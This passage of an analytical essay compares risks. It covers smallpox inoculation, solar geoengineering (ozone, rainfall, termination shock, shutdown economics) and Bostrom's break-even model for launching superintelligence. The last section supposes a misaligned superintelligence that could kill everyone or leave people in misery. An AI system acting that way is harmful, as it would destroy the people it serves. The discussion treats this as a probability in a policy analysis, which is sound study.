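| Years ahead | Survival without the cure | Survival with the cure | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
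| 10 | 90% | 88% | 8% |
| 20 | 82% | 86% | 15% |
| 40 | 67% | 83% | 28% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 55% |

The rows describe the same disease and cure over different time horizons. Over 10 years, using the cure is worse than doing nothing because its 10% launch risk is above the break-even of about 8%. The cure is the better choice for horizons longer than about 13 years, and over 40 years it is much better.

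These figures depend only on whether the patient is alive at the end of the period. Counting years lived also gives weight to the time before a death, which makes the cure less favorable because most deaths without it come late. On that measure, the 40-year break-even falls from 28% to 14%, and it takes about 27 years for the average time lived with the cure to catch up with the average without it.

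The period should cover the time during which the intervention affects the people who count. Someone aged 85 has good reason to look only a few years ahead. Under the person-affecting standard, the period ends when the last person now alive dies, which could be a very long time away if the intervention extends lives. The impersonal standard sets no such limit. But forecasting over a century means assuming that the cure will keep working and that nobody will find a safer one, and both assumptions become less reliable as the period grows.

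### Comparing many risks at once

Even inoculation put other people at risk, because those who had just undergone it could infect them. Blower explains how Bernoulli tried to estimate this danger. He reckoned that universal inoculation would give artificial smallpox to 13 people for every 8 who caught the natural disease, but that the artificial form would be 13 times less severe and four times less transmissible. On these figures, the natural disease was about 32 times as great a source of infection (13 × 4 × 8/13).

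Risk-risk analysis extends such comparisons to a whole set of risks. Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues divide it into four steps in *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025).

Analysts begin by specifying the actions they will compare. "Aerosol injection" is too vague, because the risks depend on how much material operators inject, where, for how long and under whose control. Felgenhauer and colleagues' 2022 report adds that the emissions path and the amount of adaptation determine how much climate risk is left for the particles to reduce. Analysts must also decide how many alternatives to include. *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, by Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, accepts that a simple version compares only a future with solar geoengineering and one without it, but recommends a fuller version that also covers deeper emission cuts, carbon removal, adaptation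 and combinations of these. The complaint that the method forces a choice between two options therefore applies only to studies that leave these alternatives out.

Next, analysts list every important benefit and harm of each action. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) sorts these into good and bad effects on the target risk, which the action is meant to reduce, and good and bad effects on other risks, called co-benefits and countervailing risks. For inoculation, the target risk was death from smallpox. The benefit was protection from the disease, and the harm was deaths from artificial smallpox. The physician David Hartley also expected inoculation to get an epidemic through a town quickly so that trade could resume, which would be a co-benefit. If inoculation had spread other diseases, as some people feared, that would have been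 a countervailing risk.

It is hard to know when to stop listing risks. *A risk-risk assessment framework for solar radiation modification* (Harrison, Pasztor and Schmidt, 2021) cites a list of 28 possible risks and concerns for aerosol injection alone. Borsuk and colleagues want to include political dangers such as international conflict, even if nobody can quantify them. A long list helps the decision-maker identify who would bear each risk and should therefore be consulted.

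The third step is to define the events that would count as harm, or as less benefit than expected, and to estimate their likelihood, size, timing and distribution, with the uncertainty in each estimate. For example, the probability of drought can be estimated only after someone specifies a region, a period and a severity. Hartley's case for inoculation shows how easily an estimate can go wrong. In 1733 he calculated that inoculating 3,000 people in Bury St Edmunds would kill 60 of them, whereas smallpox would kill 500, according to Spadafora. The figure of 500 applies a death rate of 1 in 6 to the whole group, which assumes that everyone would catch the disease. If fewer than 360 had caught it, inoculation would have killed more people than it saved. Where experts cannot agree on a probability, the decision needs other rules.

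Finally, analysts compare the actions, aiming to reduce overall risk. They can convert everything into one unit, such as years of life, or report each risk separately and leave the weighing to others. Borsuk and colleagues say that the method imposes no particular metric or decision rule, and that it can support cost-benefit analysis, precautionary reasoning or an approach based on justice. Two careful analysts could therefore complete all four steps and recommend different actions. To limit such disputes, Harrison and colleagues suggest basing the assessment on objectives that countries have already agreed, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Settling the objectives before seeing the results also makes it harder to choose ones that favour a preferred option.

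The comparison may also lead to a better design. Wiener and colleagues point out that a sunshade in space would cool the planet without the acid deposition and ozone loss that sulphate particles can cause. But countries might fight over the scarce orbital position it would need, so the new design has to go through the same four steps.

### Common errors

A frequent mistake is to count the risks of an intervention but not the risks of going without it. In June 1763 the Parlement of Paris, the chief French law court, temporarily restricted inoculation during an outbreak that some people blamed on it. The worry was reasonable, but the restriction also left people exposed to natural smallpox. Wiener and colleagues stress that creating a new risk is not enough reason to refuse an intervention. The new risk may be smaller than the one it replaces, and even a larger one may be a reason to redesign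 the intervention rather than drop it. Voltaire, who campaigned for inoculation in France, made the opposite mistake. He claimed that it killed only people who were already infirm or dying, which Jurin's figures contradict.

Another mistake is to compare the worst case for an intervention with the average case for the problem it addresses. Some smallpox epidemics killed more than a third of those infected and others fewer than 1 in 40, so supporters and opponents of inoculation could each pick an epidemic that supported their view. Both sides of the comparison should use the same kind of case, whether average or worst. McLaren would compare termination shock with climate tipping points for this reason, and his Legal Planet article adds another worst case, that pursuing geoengineering might trigger a nuclear conflict. An uneven comparison is acceptable only when it works against the analyst's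 own conclusion. Bernoulli, for example, used what he believed was the highest plausible risk of inoculation and still found inoculation better than going without it.

People also multiply probabilities as if the events were independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cooling programme will stop suddenly, and a 5% chance of a war that would leave countries unable to cope with the rapid warming caused by a sudden stop. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the war would itself stop the programme, the chance of both is 5%, twenty times higher. *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (Sanderson, Baur and colleagues, 2026) calls for assessments that also account for how societies react.

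Bernoulli's model has a weakness of this kind because it assumes that a child saved from smallpox is no more likely than other children to die of something else. Dietz and Heesterbeek call this the model's key assumption and cite evidence that it needs modifying. If the children saved by inoculation had been frail enough to halve the gain in life expectancy, the break-even risk would have fallen from 10.6% to about 5.6%.

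Adding up different kinds of harm without stating the weights is harder to spot, because the total looks like a plain fact. Voltaire estimated that out of every 100 people, smallpox killed 20 and permanently disfigured another 20. He combined the two into a fraction of humanity "killed or disfigured", which he gave as one-fifth, although his own numbers give two-fifths. The harm is equivalent to 21 deaths if disfigurement is 5% as bad as death, and 30 if it is half as bad.

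Bernoulli stated how he weighed different lives, and few people today would accept his weights. If inoculation killed exactly 100 in every 943 newborns, it would leave average life expectancy unchanged, but he argued that society would still benefit. Of 1,300 newborns, 138 would die immediately, but 576 would be alive at 25, compared with 565 without inoculation. He thought this a good exchange because the loss would fall "solely on children useless to the State".

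## The comparison for solar geoengineering

To compare a world with aerosol injection to one without it, scientists usually run a climate model twice with the same greenhouse gas emissions and add the particles to one of the runs. The result depends heavily on which emissions scenario they choose. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate emissions scenario, which matches governments' near- and medium-term pledges better than the other standard scenarios do. Many older studies assume very high emissions, which researchers now generally consider implausible, according to *World Climate Research Programme lighthouse activity* (Haywood, Boucher and colleagues, 2025). Starting from a hotter world makes cooling look more valuable and a sudden stop look more dangerous.

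The size of the deployment matters too. A moderate deployment would cool the world by up to about 1°C while emissions fell, whereas a large one would cool it by 2°C or more to offset emissions that stayed high. Good results for a moderate deployment are not evidence that a large one would be safe.

### Temperature and rainfall

Lee and colleagues used four climate models to simulate injecting equal amounts of sulphur dioxide at 30° north and 30° south from 2035, adjusting the total every year to hold warming near 1.5°C. In all four, each million tonnes a year cooled the world by about 0.1°C, so 1°C of cooling would take about 10 million tonnes a year. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the models differ in how much sunlight a tonne would block and in how much cooling a given loss of sunlight would cause, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

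The land cooled more than the ocean in every model, and the particles offset the extra rain and snow that warming would bring to middle and high latitudes. The models' results differed on tropical rainfall and on how much of the Arctic's extra warming would remain.

A world cooled by particles is also drier than one that never warmed as much. In an older modelling experiment with a large deployment, global rainfall late this century was about 3.8% lower than in an equally warm world without particles, according to *Identifying the sources of uncertainty in climate model simulations*. Dimming the sun instead of adding particles reduced rainfall by only 2.1%. Part of the difference arises because the particles absorb heat and warm the lower stratosphere, which suppresses tropical rain regardless of surface temperature. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere*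 (2025) examines this effect in finer detail and finds that, without surface cooling, the particles do not alter the tropical circulation as earlier work had suggested.

Where operators inject the particles would therefore matter a great deal. Injection at the equator tends to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little. The newer design that Lee and colleagues tested reduced rainfall less, especially in the tropics and over land, but it also started from lower emissions, so the design may not explain all of the difference. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combination of injection latitudes differed substantially between two leading climate models. A government can be fairly confident that the particles would cool the planet, but not that a plan designed with one model would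 produce the expected rainfall.

### Deaths from heat and cold

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) made the first numerical comparison of the lives cooling might save and the deaths the particles might cause. One co-author is David Keith, the advocate of geoengineering research whose arguments Clark examined.

They modelled a world about 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, close to where current policies lead, and then simulated dimming the sun by 1.7%, which removed 2.2°C of the warming. To estimate deaths, they applied the historical relationship between temperature and mortality in 40 countries to 24,378 regions covering the globe. They assumed that the population in 2080 would be 11.7 billion, with higher incomes than today, and that people would have adapted to whichever climate they lived in.

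Each degree of cooling prevented about 400,000 deaths a year in the central estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Hot, poor regions benefited most, while death rates rose in some cold, rich ones. For each degree of cooling, the yearly death rate fell by 4 per 100,000 people in Delhi and rose by 14 per 100,000 in Boston. About 65% of the world's population faced a lower risk of death and 35% a higher one.

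Harding and colleagues compared these gains with an earlier estimate that the same cooling would cause about 26,000 extra deaths a year through air pollution and ultraviolet light. In their central estimates, the benefits were 13 times the harms. Allowing for uncertainty, they found a 61% chance that the benefits would exceed the harms.

Side effects of the particles account for very little of the doubt behind the 61% chance, which would rise to only 65% without them. Nearly all of the doubt is about whether cooling would save more people from heat than it would expose to cold. The same doubt applies to cooling the planet by cutting emissions, and Harding and colleagues found no evidence that emission cuts would prevent more deaths per degree of cooling. The possible gains from altering the planet's climate are also about twice as large as the possible losses, so the expected value is better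 than it would be if they were equal.

The result depends on the model, however. In a second model, which simulated actual particles and spread the cooling more evenly between the tropics and the poles, injection in the 2050s prevented only 0.1 deaths per 100,000 people for each degree of cooling, compared with 4 in the first model. With side effects included, injection in the second model slightly increased deaths in the 2040s but prevented 8 per 100,000 by the end of the century, when the world would have been much hotter without it. An early deployment might therefore save few or no lives from heat.

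If incomes stayed at their 2015 level and people did not adapt to the new climate, each degree of cooling would prevent 21 deaths per 100,000 instead of 4. These figures exclude deaths from drought, hunger, storms and war. Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio is not enough to justify deployment.

### Side effects of the particles

Sulphate particles promote chemical reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. In *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects*, Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026) simulated the same layer of particles in five models, with enough particles to offset warming after 2025 on a moderate emissions path. In every model, the total amount of ozone overhead fell during the first three decades, by at most about 10 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone. The global average is around 300 units,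 so the loss would be at most about 3%.

Ozone loss from a moderate deployment is therefore well established but modest. It could still delay the ozone layer's recovery by decades, according to SRM360's *Risk-Risk Analysis*, and so prolong the extra risk of skin cancer. A large deployment could do disproportionately more damage. *Potential non-linearities in the high latitude circulation and ozone response* reports simulations of three levels of cooling, in which each increase in cooling brought a more than proportional increase in springtime ozone loss over Antarctica.

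The effect on air pollution is harder to assess. The particles eventually sink into the air people breathe, but sulphur emitted at ground level exposes people to about 25 times as much fine-particle pollution per tonne as sulphur released in the stratosphere, according to *Surface Air Quality*, an assessment by the research non-profit Reflective. Changes in the weather affect air pollution more than the sinking particles do. For instance, rain washes pollution out of the air, so the air gets dirtier where rainfall decreases.

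*Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small* (Wang, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compares ten simulations in which stratospheric aerosol injection held warming at 1.5°C with ten that had the same emissions and no injection. By the 2060s, deaths from air pollution were 0.4% lower with injection, but the results ranged from 1.9% lower to 1.5% higher. On this evidence, injection could slightly raise or lower pollution deaths, and ordinary clean-air policies would affect them more.

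Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier estimate that Harding and colleagues used, because it assumed a fixed particle size and could not account for how winds and chemistry would respond. But their own model leaves out nitrate particles, which the earlier researchers identified as the main cause of the extra pollution. Reflective thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that 0.5°C of cooling would raise pollution deaths by more than 2%. If polluted air kills four million people a year, 2% would be 80,000 deaths. By Harding and colleagues' central estimate, the same cooling would prevent roughly 200,000 deaths from heat and cold, so the extra pollution could offset much of the benefit but probably not all of it.

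Regional rainfall is the least predictable of the physical harms. SRM360 reports that rainfall in some places would probably change more with injection than with warming alone, and that injecting in only one hemisphere would shift tropical rains, with severe consequences. Tang and Kemp add that monsoon regions would probably receive less rain under a large deployment. Nobody has yet turned these changes into a global estimate of lost harvests or lives that could be compared with the mortality figures.

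With the same emissions, the oceans would acidify about as much with injection as without it, so acidification limits what injection can achieve but is not a new harm. It would become a harm of injection if injection led governments to cut emissions more slowly. Injection might also reduce acidification slightly. SRM360 notes that a cooler world would release less carbon dioxide and methane from permafrost and wetlands. Haywood and colleagues think that plants might absorb more carbon, though they warn that this effect could weaken or reverse as the cooling increased.

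The evidence on conflict consists of arguments and historical comparisons, and nobody has a credible estimate of its probability. Countries might fight over who controls the temperature, or blame each other's aircraft for a failed monsoon. Tang and Kemp consider it plausible that injection could contribute to a major war, even a nuclear one, although they call its potential to set off other catastrophes tenuous. SRM360 points out that severe warming could also increase international tension. A moderate programme that most countries had agreed to would give them less to fight over than a large one run by a few countries.

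### How a termination shock would unfold

Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the world by 2.7°C, but particles are limiting the warming to 1.7°C, masking 1°C. If war, sabotage, economic collapse or a political dispute grounds the aircraft, little happens at first, because the existing particles stay up for months. As they fall out, the masked warming returns.

*Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that this would take only five to eight years. Haywood and colleagues allow a decade or two for the climate to return fully to the state it would have had without the particles. If 1°C of warming returned over eight years, the world would warm by 0.125°C a year, about seven times the average pace expected under current policies for the rest of this century.

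If injections stopped suddenly, the world would end up no hotter than it would have been with the same emissions and no injections. But farmers, builders and ecosystems would have less than a decade to adjust to changes that would otherwise have taken half a century. The danger depends on how much warming the particles are masking and how quickly it returns, so a programme becomes more dangerous to stop as it grows.

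### The dispute over backup systems

In 2018 the geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that people had overstated this risk. Their main point was that temperatures would not rise appreciably at once, so operators could prevent the shock by resuming injection within a few months. A lasting shock could happen only if every capable country were unable or unwilling to resume before the particles had fallen out.

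They proposed spreading the equipment across many countries, keeping spare aircraft and other hardware ready, and guarding the sites the way power plants or military bases are guarded. They also argued that cost would not stop anyone from resuming the programme, because world output would have to fall by more than 90% before it cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. They thought that, even without backups, stopping a programme that masked less than 0.1°C of warming would cause no significant shock. Operators could safely end a larger programme by phasing it out over fifty years for each degree masked, so that the warming returned at 0.02°C a year.

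The political theorist McKinnon replies in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that these "relatively simple" policies assume extraordinary cooperation. States and private companies would have to trust each other for decades or even centuries. Dispersal might not help either, because if China made the aircraft, Russia the nozzles and Iran the sulphur compounds, an earthquake in one country could halt the whole programme. Duplicating each part elsewhere would at least double the cost, and the countries holding the duplicates would have to coordinate with the original suppliers.

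In Parker and Irvine's simpler arrangement, one country or a small group keeps a complete spare system. McKinnon thinks this could be worse, because whoever took over after a failure would control the world's temperature. Countries might race to build their own systems, and some might sabotage the existing programme to gain control. She also rejects the argument from cost, because governments have failed to take many climate measures they could easily afford.

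Her last point is the strongest, but even a selfish government would have a reason to resume injection. Cutting emissions costs a country money now and mostly benefits other people later, whereas resuming injection would protect that country from rapid warming within a few years. Sabotage is also less attractive than she suggests, since the saboteur would suffer the shock too if the takeover failed. And a programme could avoid the problem of scattered parts by building several complete systems.

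Parker and Irvine are therefore persuasive about accidents and local disasters, but much less so about a war between the countries that hold the equipment, or about governments that deliberately stop the flights because they blame the particles for a drought. Spare aircraft don't help if their owners shoot down each other's planes or disagree about whether to fly them.

### The economics of a permanent shutdown

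Estrada and colleagues calculated how unlikely a permanent shutdown would have to be for aerosol injection to reduce expected economic damage. Let q be the probability that the programme fails for good in any given year, Fₜ the total damage if it fails in year t, and S the total damage if it never fails. Over n years, the expected damage is

Σ (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ q Fₜ + (1 − q)ⁿ S,

where the sum runs from year 1 to year n. They discounted future damage at 1.5% a year and compared the result with the damage expected without injection. A value of 0.5% for q means a chance of almost 40% that the programme will fail within a century.

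Most economists' estimates of climate damage depend only on how warm the world becomes. Estrada and colleagues added a second kind of damage that depends on how fast it warms, because rapid change might push parts of the climate past tipping points. They treated warming of 0.015°C a year as safe. In their model, the chance of catastrophe is about 2% at six times that pace, 50% at eight times and 98% at ten times. A full catastrophe at 3°C of warming would cost a quarter of world output, on top of ordinary climate damage, and the higher risk would last for the rest of the century.

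On this curve, if 1°C of masked warming returned evenly over eight years, that alone would create about a two-in-three chance of catastrophe. The chance would be close to zero if only 0.3°C returned over the same period, or if the full degree took fifty years to return.

Estrada and colleagues first assumed very high emissions with no mitigation, and enough injection to mask 2.1°C of warming by 2100. Injection reduced expected damage only if the yearly chance of permanent failure was below about 0.5%. The limit rose to 4.5% if the masked warming took 20 years to return. Losses were greatest when the chance of failure was about 3% a year, because programmes less reliable than that tended to fail early, before they masked much warming. If serious emission cuts began in 2030, injection was beneficial in most of the cases they tested, but not when the warming returned in under five years.

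They also tested fixed amounts of cooling, with yearly failure risks from 0% to 10% and rebounds lasting from 1 to 20 years. The table shows the share of these combinations in which injection did more harm than good.

| Amount of cooling | Emission cuts from 2030 | No emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| 1°C | Less than half | More than half |
| 2°C | 59.4% | 95.9% |

These shares show how the danger grows with the amount of cooling and shrinks with mitigation. They are not probabilities, because the table weights a 9% yearly risk of failure the same as a 0.1% risk.

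Earlier economic studies reached more favourable conclusions. For example, *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* reports that stabilising temperature could modestly raise world income, although its results vary with the statistical method. It does not include the risk of a shutdown. When Estrada and colleagues set that risk to zero, injection was always better than no intervention in their model too, so the disagreement is largely about whether the programme would last.

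The 0.5% limit is based on very high emissions, which Haywood and colleagues describe as implausible. Estrada and colleagues chose them deliberately so that catastrophe was possible with or without injection. The limit applies to the yearly risk of permanent failure, after every backup has failed. If the programme were interrupted once every 20 years on average, and one interruption in ten became permanent, that risk would be 0.5%. Parker and Irvine would expect far fewer than one in ten to become permanent, and McKinnon might expect more.

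Estrada and colleagues side with McKinnon. They argue that governments will turn to aerosol injection because they have failed to cooperate on emissions, and that the same failure makes a reliable programme unlikely. On their view, a world able to run one safely would probably have solved the emissions problem already. This applies Clark's demand for consistency to geoengineering, and it is a serious objection to any plan that combines weak mitigation with excellent management of the aerosols. It is not conclusive, because maintaining a cheap programme is easier for governments than replacing the world's energy system. But the programme would have to run without a break, whereas a few bad years of climate policy do not undo all earlier progress.

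### Vulnerability to other catastrophes

A shutdown could also come when it would do the most harm. Tang and Kemp distinguish the harm injection could do by itself from the ways it could make other disasters worse. They define a global catastrophe as an event that could kill 10% to 25% of the world's population and disrupt critical global systems. None of the known direct effects comes close to this, especially if deployment is limited. They cannot rule out an unforeseen ecological reaction, but they consider it highly unlikely.

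They worry more about what happens if another disaster strikes. A nuclear war or an extreme solar storm could ground the aircraft, and countries already short of food and electricity would then face several years of rapid warming. After a large volcanic eruption, operators might instead have to cut back injection within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the hemisphere farther from the volcano, which would require governments to agree unusually quickly.

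Smaller stresses could also add up. If injection changed growing conditions in several farming regions at once, the losses might spread through trade and finance. Tang and Kemp say researchers have barely studied such chains of failure. They worry most about what they call latent risk, a danger that stays hidden as long as the programme works. A thick layer of particles could give people decades of mild weather while the warming that would follow a collapse kept growing.

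Aerosol injection might therefore improve most years but make the worst years worse. An average of expected deaths could hide this, particularly if the analyst treats a war and a shutdown as independent events. But a hotter world is also more fragile. Tang and Kemp cite evidence that climate hazards weakened governments' responses to COVID-19, so not intervening carries some of the same vulnerability.

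Despite the title of their paper, they do not conclude that aerosol injection would be worse than warming. They examined only the risks of injection, and they note that scientists have done little of the research on extreme warming that a fair comparison of worst cases would require. The comparison would also depend on judgements about tipping points, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the chances of international cooperation. They think a small, well-coordinated deployment would carry negligible risk, but call that scenario optimistic. For now, they consider heavy reliance on aerosol injection imprudent.

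### A sceptic about the threat from warming

Ted Nordhaus, who co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a US environmental think tank, used to support research into solar geoengineering. In *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, published in Breakthrough Journal, he argues that it is the most likely route to catastrophic climate change, and perhaps the only plausible one.

Nordhaus thinks that people have greatly exaggerated the danger of warming. Deaths from climate disasters have fallen sharply while the world has warmed by about 1.5°C, because richer societies have better buildings, warnings and infrastructure. He expects slower population growth and cleaner energy to limit future emissions. He thinks ordinary warming is slow enough for people to adapt to, but a termination shock could cause the same warming within one to five years, disrupting monsoons and harvests.

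He also doubts that governments would save geoengineering for a real emergency. No clear threshold separates an emergency from ordinary bad weather, and many activists already say the emergency has arrived. A leader who wanted to respond without imposing costs on voters might be very tempted to release the particles.

The mortality research partly supports Nordhaus, who thinks climate activists overlook rising incomes and adaptation. Harding and colleagues' estimate of the lives saved by cooling falls by about four-fifths when they allow for both, and in their second model the benefit in the 2050s is close to zero. But Nordhaus is too quick to treat past resilience as a guide to the future. Adaptation has limits in places that are already very hot or very poor, and Harding and colleagues' central estimate of 400,000 deaths prevented already accounts for adaptation.

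His optimism about emissions also weakens his warning. If emissions soon peak and fall, a programme would need to mask only a little warming for a limited time, and stopping it would cause a much smaller shock. His argument is much stronger against a large deployment that governments begin in a panic and come to depend on than against a few tenths of a degree of cooling alongside falling emissions.

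### Which deployments the evidence favours

A moderate deployment would cool the planet by a few tenths of a degree, or perhaps as much as 1°C. The physical evidence favours it over the 2.7°C of warming that current policies are likely to bring if operators inject particles in both hemispheres, emissions are already falling, several countries hold complete backup systems, and there is a shared plan to phase out the injections over decades. Under these conditions, the known side effects would probably be smaller than the reduction in harm from heat, although some cold regions and some places that lost rainfall would be worse off.

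The evidence is against using 2°C or more of cooling as a substitute for emission cuts. A large deployment might prevent more deaths in an average year, because the world without it would be so hot. But ozone loss, changes in rainfall and the size of a possible rebound would grow with the amount of cooling, and a single permanent failure could outweigh decades of benefits. The evidence is also against injection in only one hemisphere, at any scale.

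Cooling by 1°C without strong mitigation falls between these cases and is a close call. In Estrada and colleagues' model, the result depends on how reliable the programme is and how slowly the warming would return if the programme stopped.

The safest deployments also achieve the least. Harding and colleagues' central estimate, scaled down, implies that 0.3°C of cooling would prevent about 120,000 deaths a year, and most of the warming would remain. A small programme may also grow. Suppose a small, well-run programme is worth 1 unit more than the no-intervention path, and one that grows large and then collapses is worth 10 units less. By the break-even formula, starting is worthwhile only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 1/11, or about 9%. The comparison therefore has to cover everything a first deployment might lead to, including an expansion that its founders did not want.

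Large gaps remain in the modelling. Most simulations assume a single, competent operator, so researchers know little about what would happen if several countries injected different materials to reach different temperatures. Haywood and colleagues found no systematic study that combined several cooling methods with carbon removal in realistic scenarios. No one has estimated how many deaths changes in rainfall would cause or prevent worldwide, or modelled a shutdown during a nuclear war in enough detail to compare it with the same war in a hotter world. The yearly chance of permanent failure could decide the comparison, but Estrada and colleagues had to try a range of values because no one has run such a programme.

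## The comparison for advanced AI

People hope for far larger gains from superintelligence than from aerosol injection, so the break-even risk can be far higher. In Bostrom's simplest model, it is about 97%.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone who faced that risk every year could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007). If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

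(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so the launch risk p must be below 97%. He considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

If success brought only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after success were also twice as good, because the 60 years would then count as 120.

The 97% depends on four assumptions: only people who already exist count, every year of life has equal value however distant it is, success almost certainly brings very long lives, and the only alternative to launching is never launching.

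### Distant years and disappointing successes

D'Alembert's objection to Bernoulli applies here too. Bostrom's later models allow for it by giving less weight to each additional year of a long life, using a typical weighting from health economics. This makes little difference to the simple comparison. If the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk falls only to 93%.

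Discounting matters much more. At 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, a year of life 50 years from now counts less than a quarter as much as a year of life now. A life with a constant yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ is worth 1/(m + ρ), so the break-even risk is 1 − (0.0007 + 0.03)/(0.025 + 0.03), or 44%.

A launch could also avoid catastrophe but bring fewer benefits than hoped. The AI might be safe but unable to reverse ageing, or its owners might keep the best treatments for themselves. The table applies the same formulas to several such outcomes.

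| What a launch brings if it avoids catastrophe | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 44% |
| An even chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 94% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 15% |

Doubts about life extension barely matter to someone who values distant years fully, because even a 10% chance of 1,400 years is a huge gain. For someone who discounts those years, the same doubts can greatly lower the acceptable launch risk, perhaps to 7%, even when counting only people now alive. But discounting does not always favour caution. If life after success were twice as good from the start, someone who discounts would want it sooner, and the 44% in the table would rise to 72%.

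Failure could also be worse than death. If a failed launch left people in misery for 1,400 years, and each of those years were as bad as a year of success would be good, the undiscounted break-even risk would be 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable.

### A chance of extinction or certain deaths

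In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic bases an objection on this, imagining a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. The model ranks this massacre equally with a gamble that has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, because each person's life expectancy is the same. Almost everyone would find the massacre monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the massacre would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild and have children.

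The best reply is that the massacre is monstrous for reasons unrelated to life expectancy. It sacrifices most people to benefit a few, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. Deliberately killing people may also be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead. Someone could therefore reject the massacre and still accept the gamble.

This reply answers the charge that the two are morally alike, but it doesn't make 97% a good guide to action. A company that launches superintelligence is doing more than allowing a technology to go ahead, and the model still gives no weight to the loss of all later generations. Bostrom claims that, on his assumptions, a launch with a risk below 97% would raise life expectancy. He doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

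### Future generations and what people want

Häggström objects that the model also ignores most of what people want. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake while a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. Häggström replies that this covers only people now alive, whereas he cares about future generations too. He also imagines asking ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a gamble on people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

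He is guessing at the answers, and people often judge unfamiliar risks badly. Governments also spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations, which suggests that most voters do not strictly follow the impersonal standard. But voters can care less about future people than about living ones and still care whether there are any future people.

A rough calculation shows how much future people could matter. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Suppose each of them would live for 80 years whether or not today's generation launches superintelligence. The extra centuries for people now alive would be tiny compared with the years of life lost to extinction, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 74,000.

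If superintelligence would also give every future person 1,400 years of life, and the only alternative is never to build it, the break-even risk changes to 94%. But later generations could still build it themselves, perhaps more safely, if it isn't launched now. Launching now or never is therefore the wrong comparison for anyone who counts future people.

Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal standard for later work. But he presents surgery as the right analogy for superintelligence in general, although his calculations support it only for existing people.

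### Narrower AI as a third option

AI does not have to be superintelligent to help with medicine. A system that designs drugs or interprets scans could save lives without the general abilities it would need to take over the world. Bostrom warns that specialised AI could still help people make new bioweapons or swarms of autonomous drones. But extinction through the AI's own actions would be much less likely than with a superintelligent system.

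He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones (2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy. The slowest steps in a process, which he calls weak links, limit what the faster steps can achieve, so large gains have to wait until AI can do nearly all the steps.

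Trials would also delay a superintelligence's treatments, because finding a molecule sooner does not shorten the time it takes to see whether patients live longer. If the treatments arrived ten years after a successful launch, about 22% of people now alive would die before receiving them. The break-even risk would fall from 97% to 96% without discounting, and from 44% to 31% with it. Slow trials are therefore a reason to prefer superintelligence to narrower AI only if superintelligence could shorten them, for instance by predicting a drug's effects so reliably that regulators would accept less testing.

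Narrower AI could change the decision without matching superintelligence. If it gave people 200 more years of life instead of 40, the break-even risk for superintelligence would fall from 97% to 86% without discounting, and from 44% to 12% with discounting. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments could justify a long delay. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years to launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today.

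In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a related possibility, in which AI can do all economically valuable work but people still make the important decisions. They expect growth to speed up but not explode, because human decisions would slow everything down. They also doubt that this arrangement would last, since firms that handed their decisions to machines would outcompete those that did not. Competition could also push narrower AI to become more general. There is good reason to develop medical AI before accepting a large launch risk, but nobody can yet count on it to extend lives by decades.

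### Jones's model of growth and extinction

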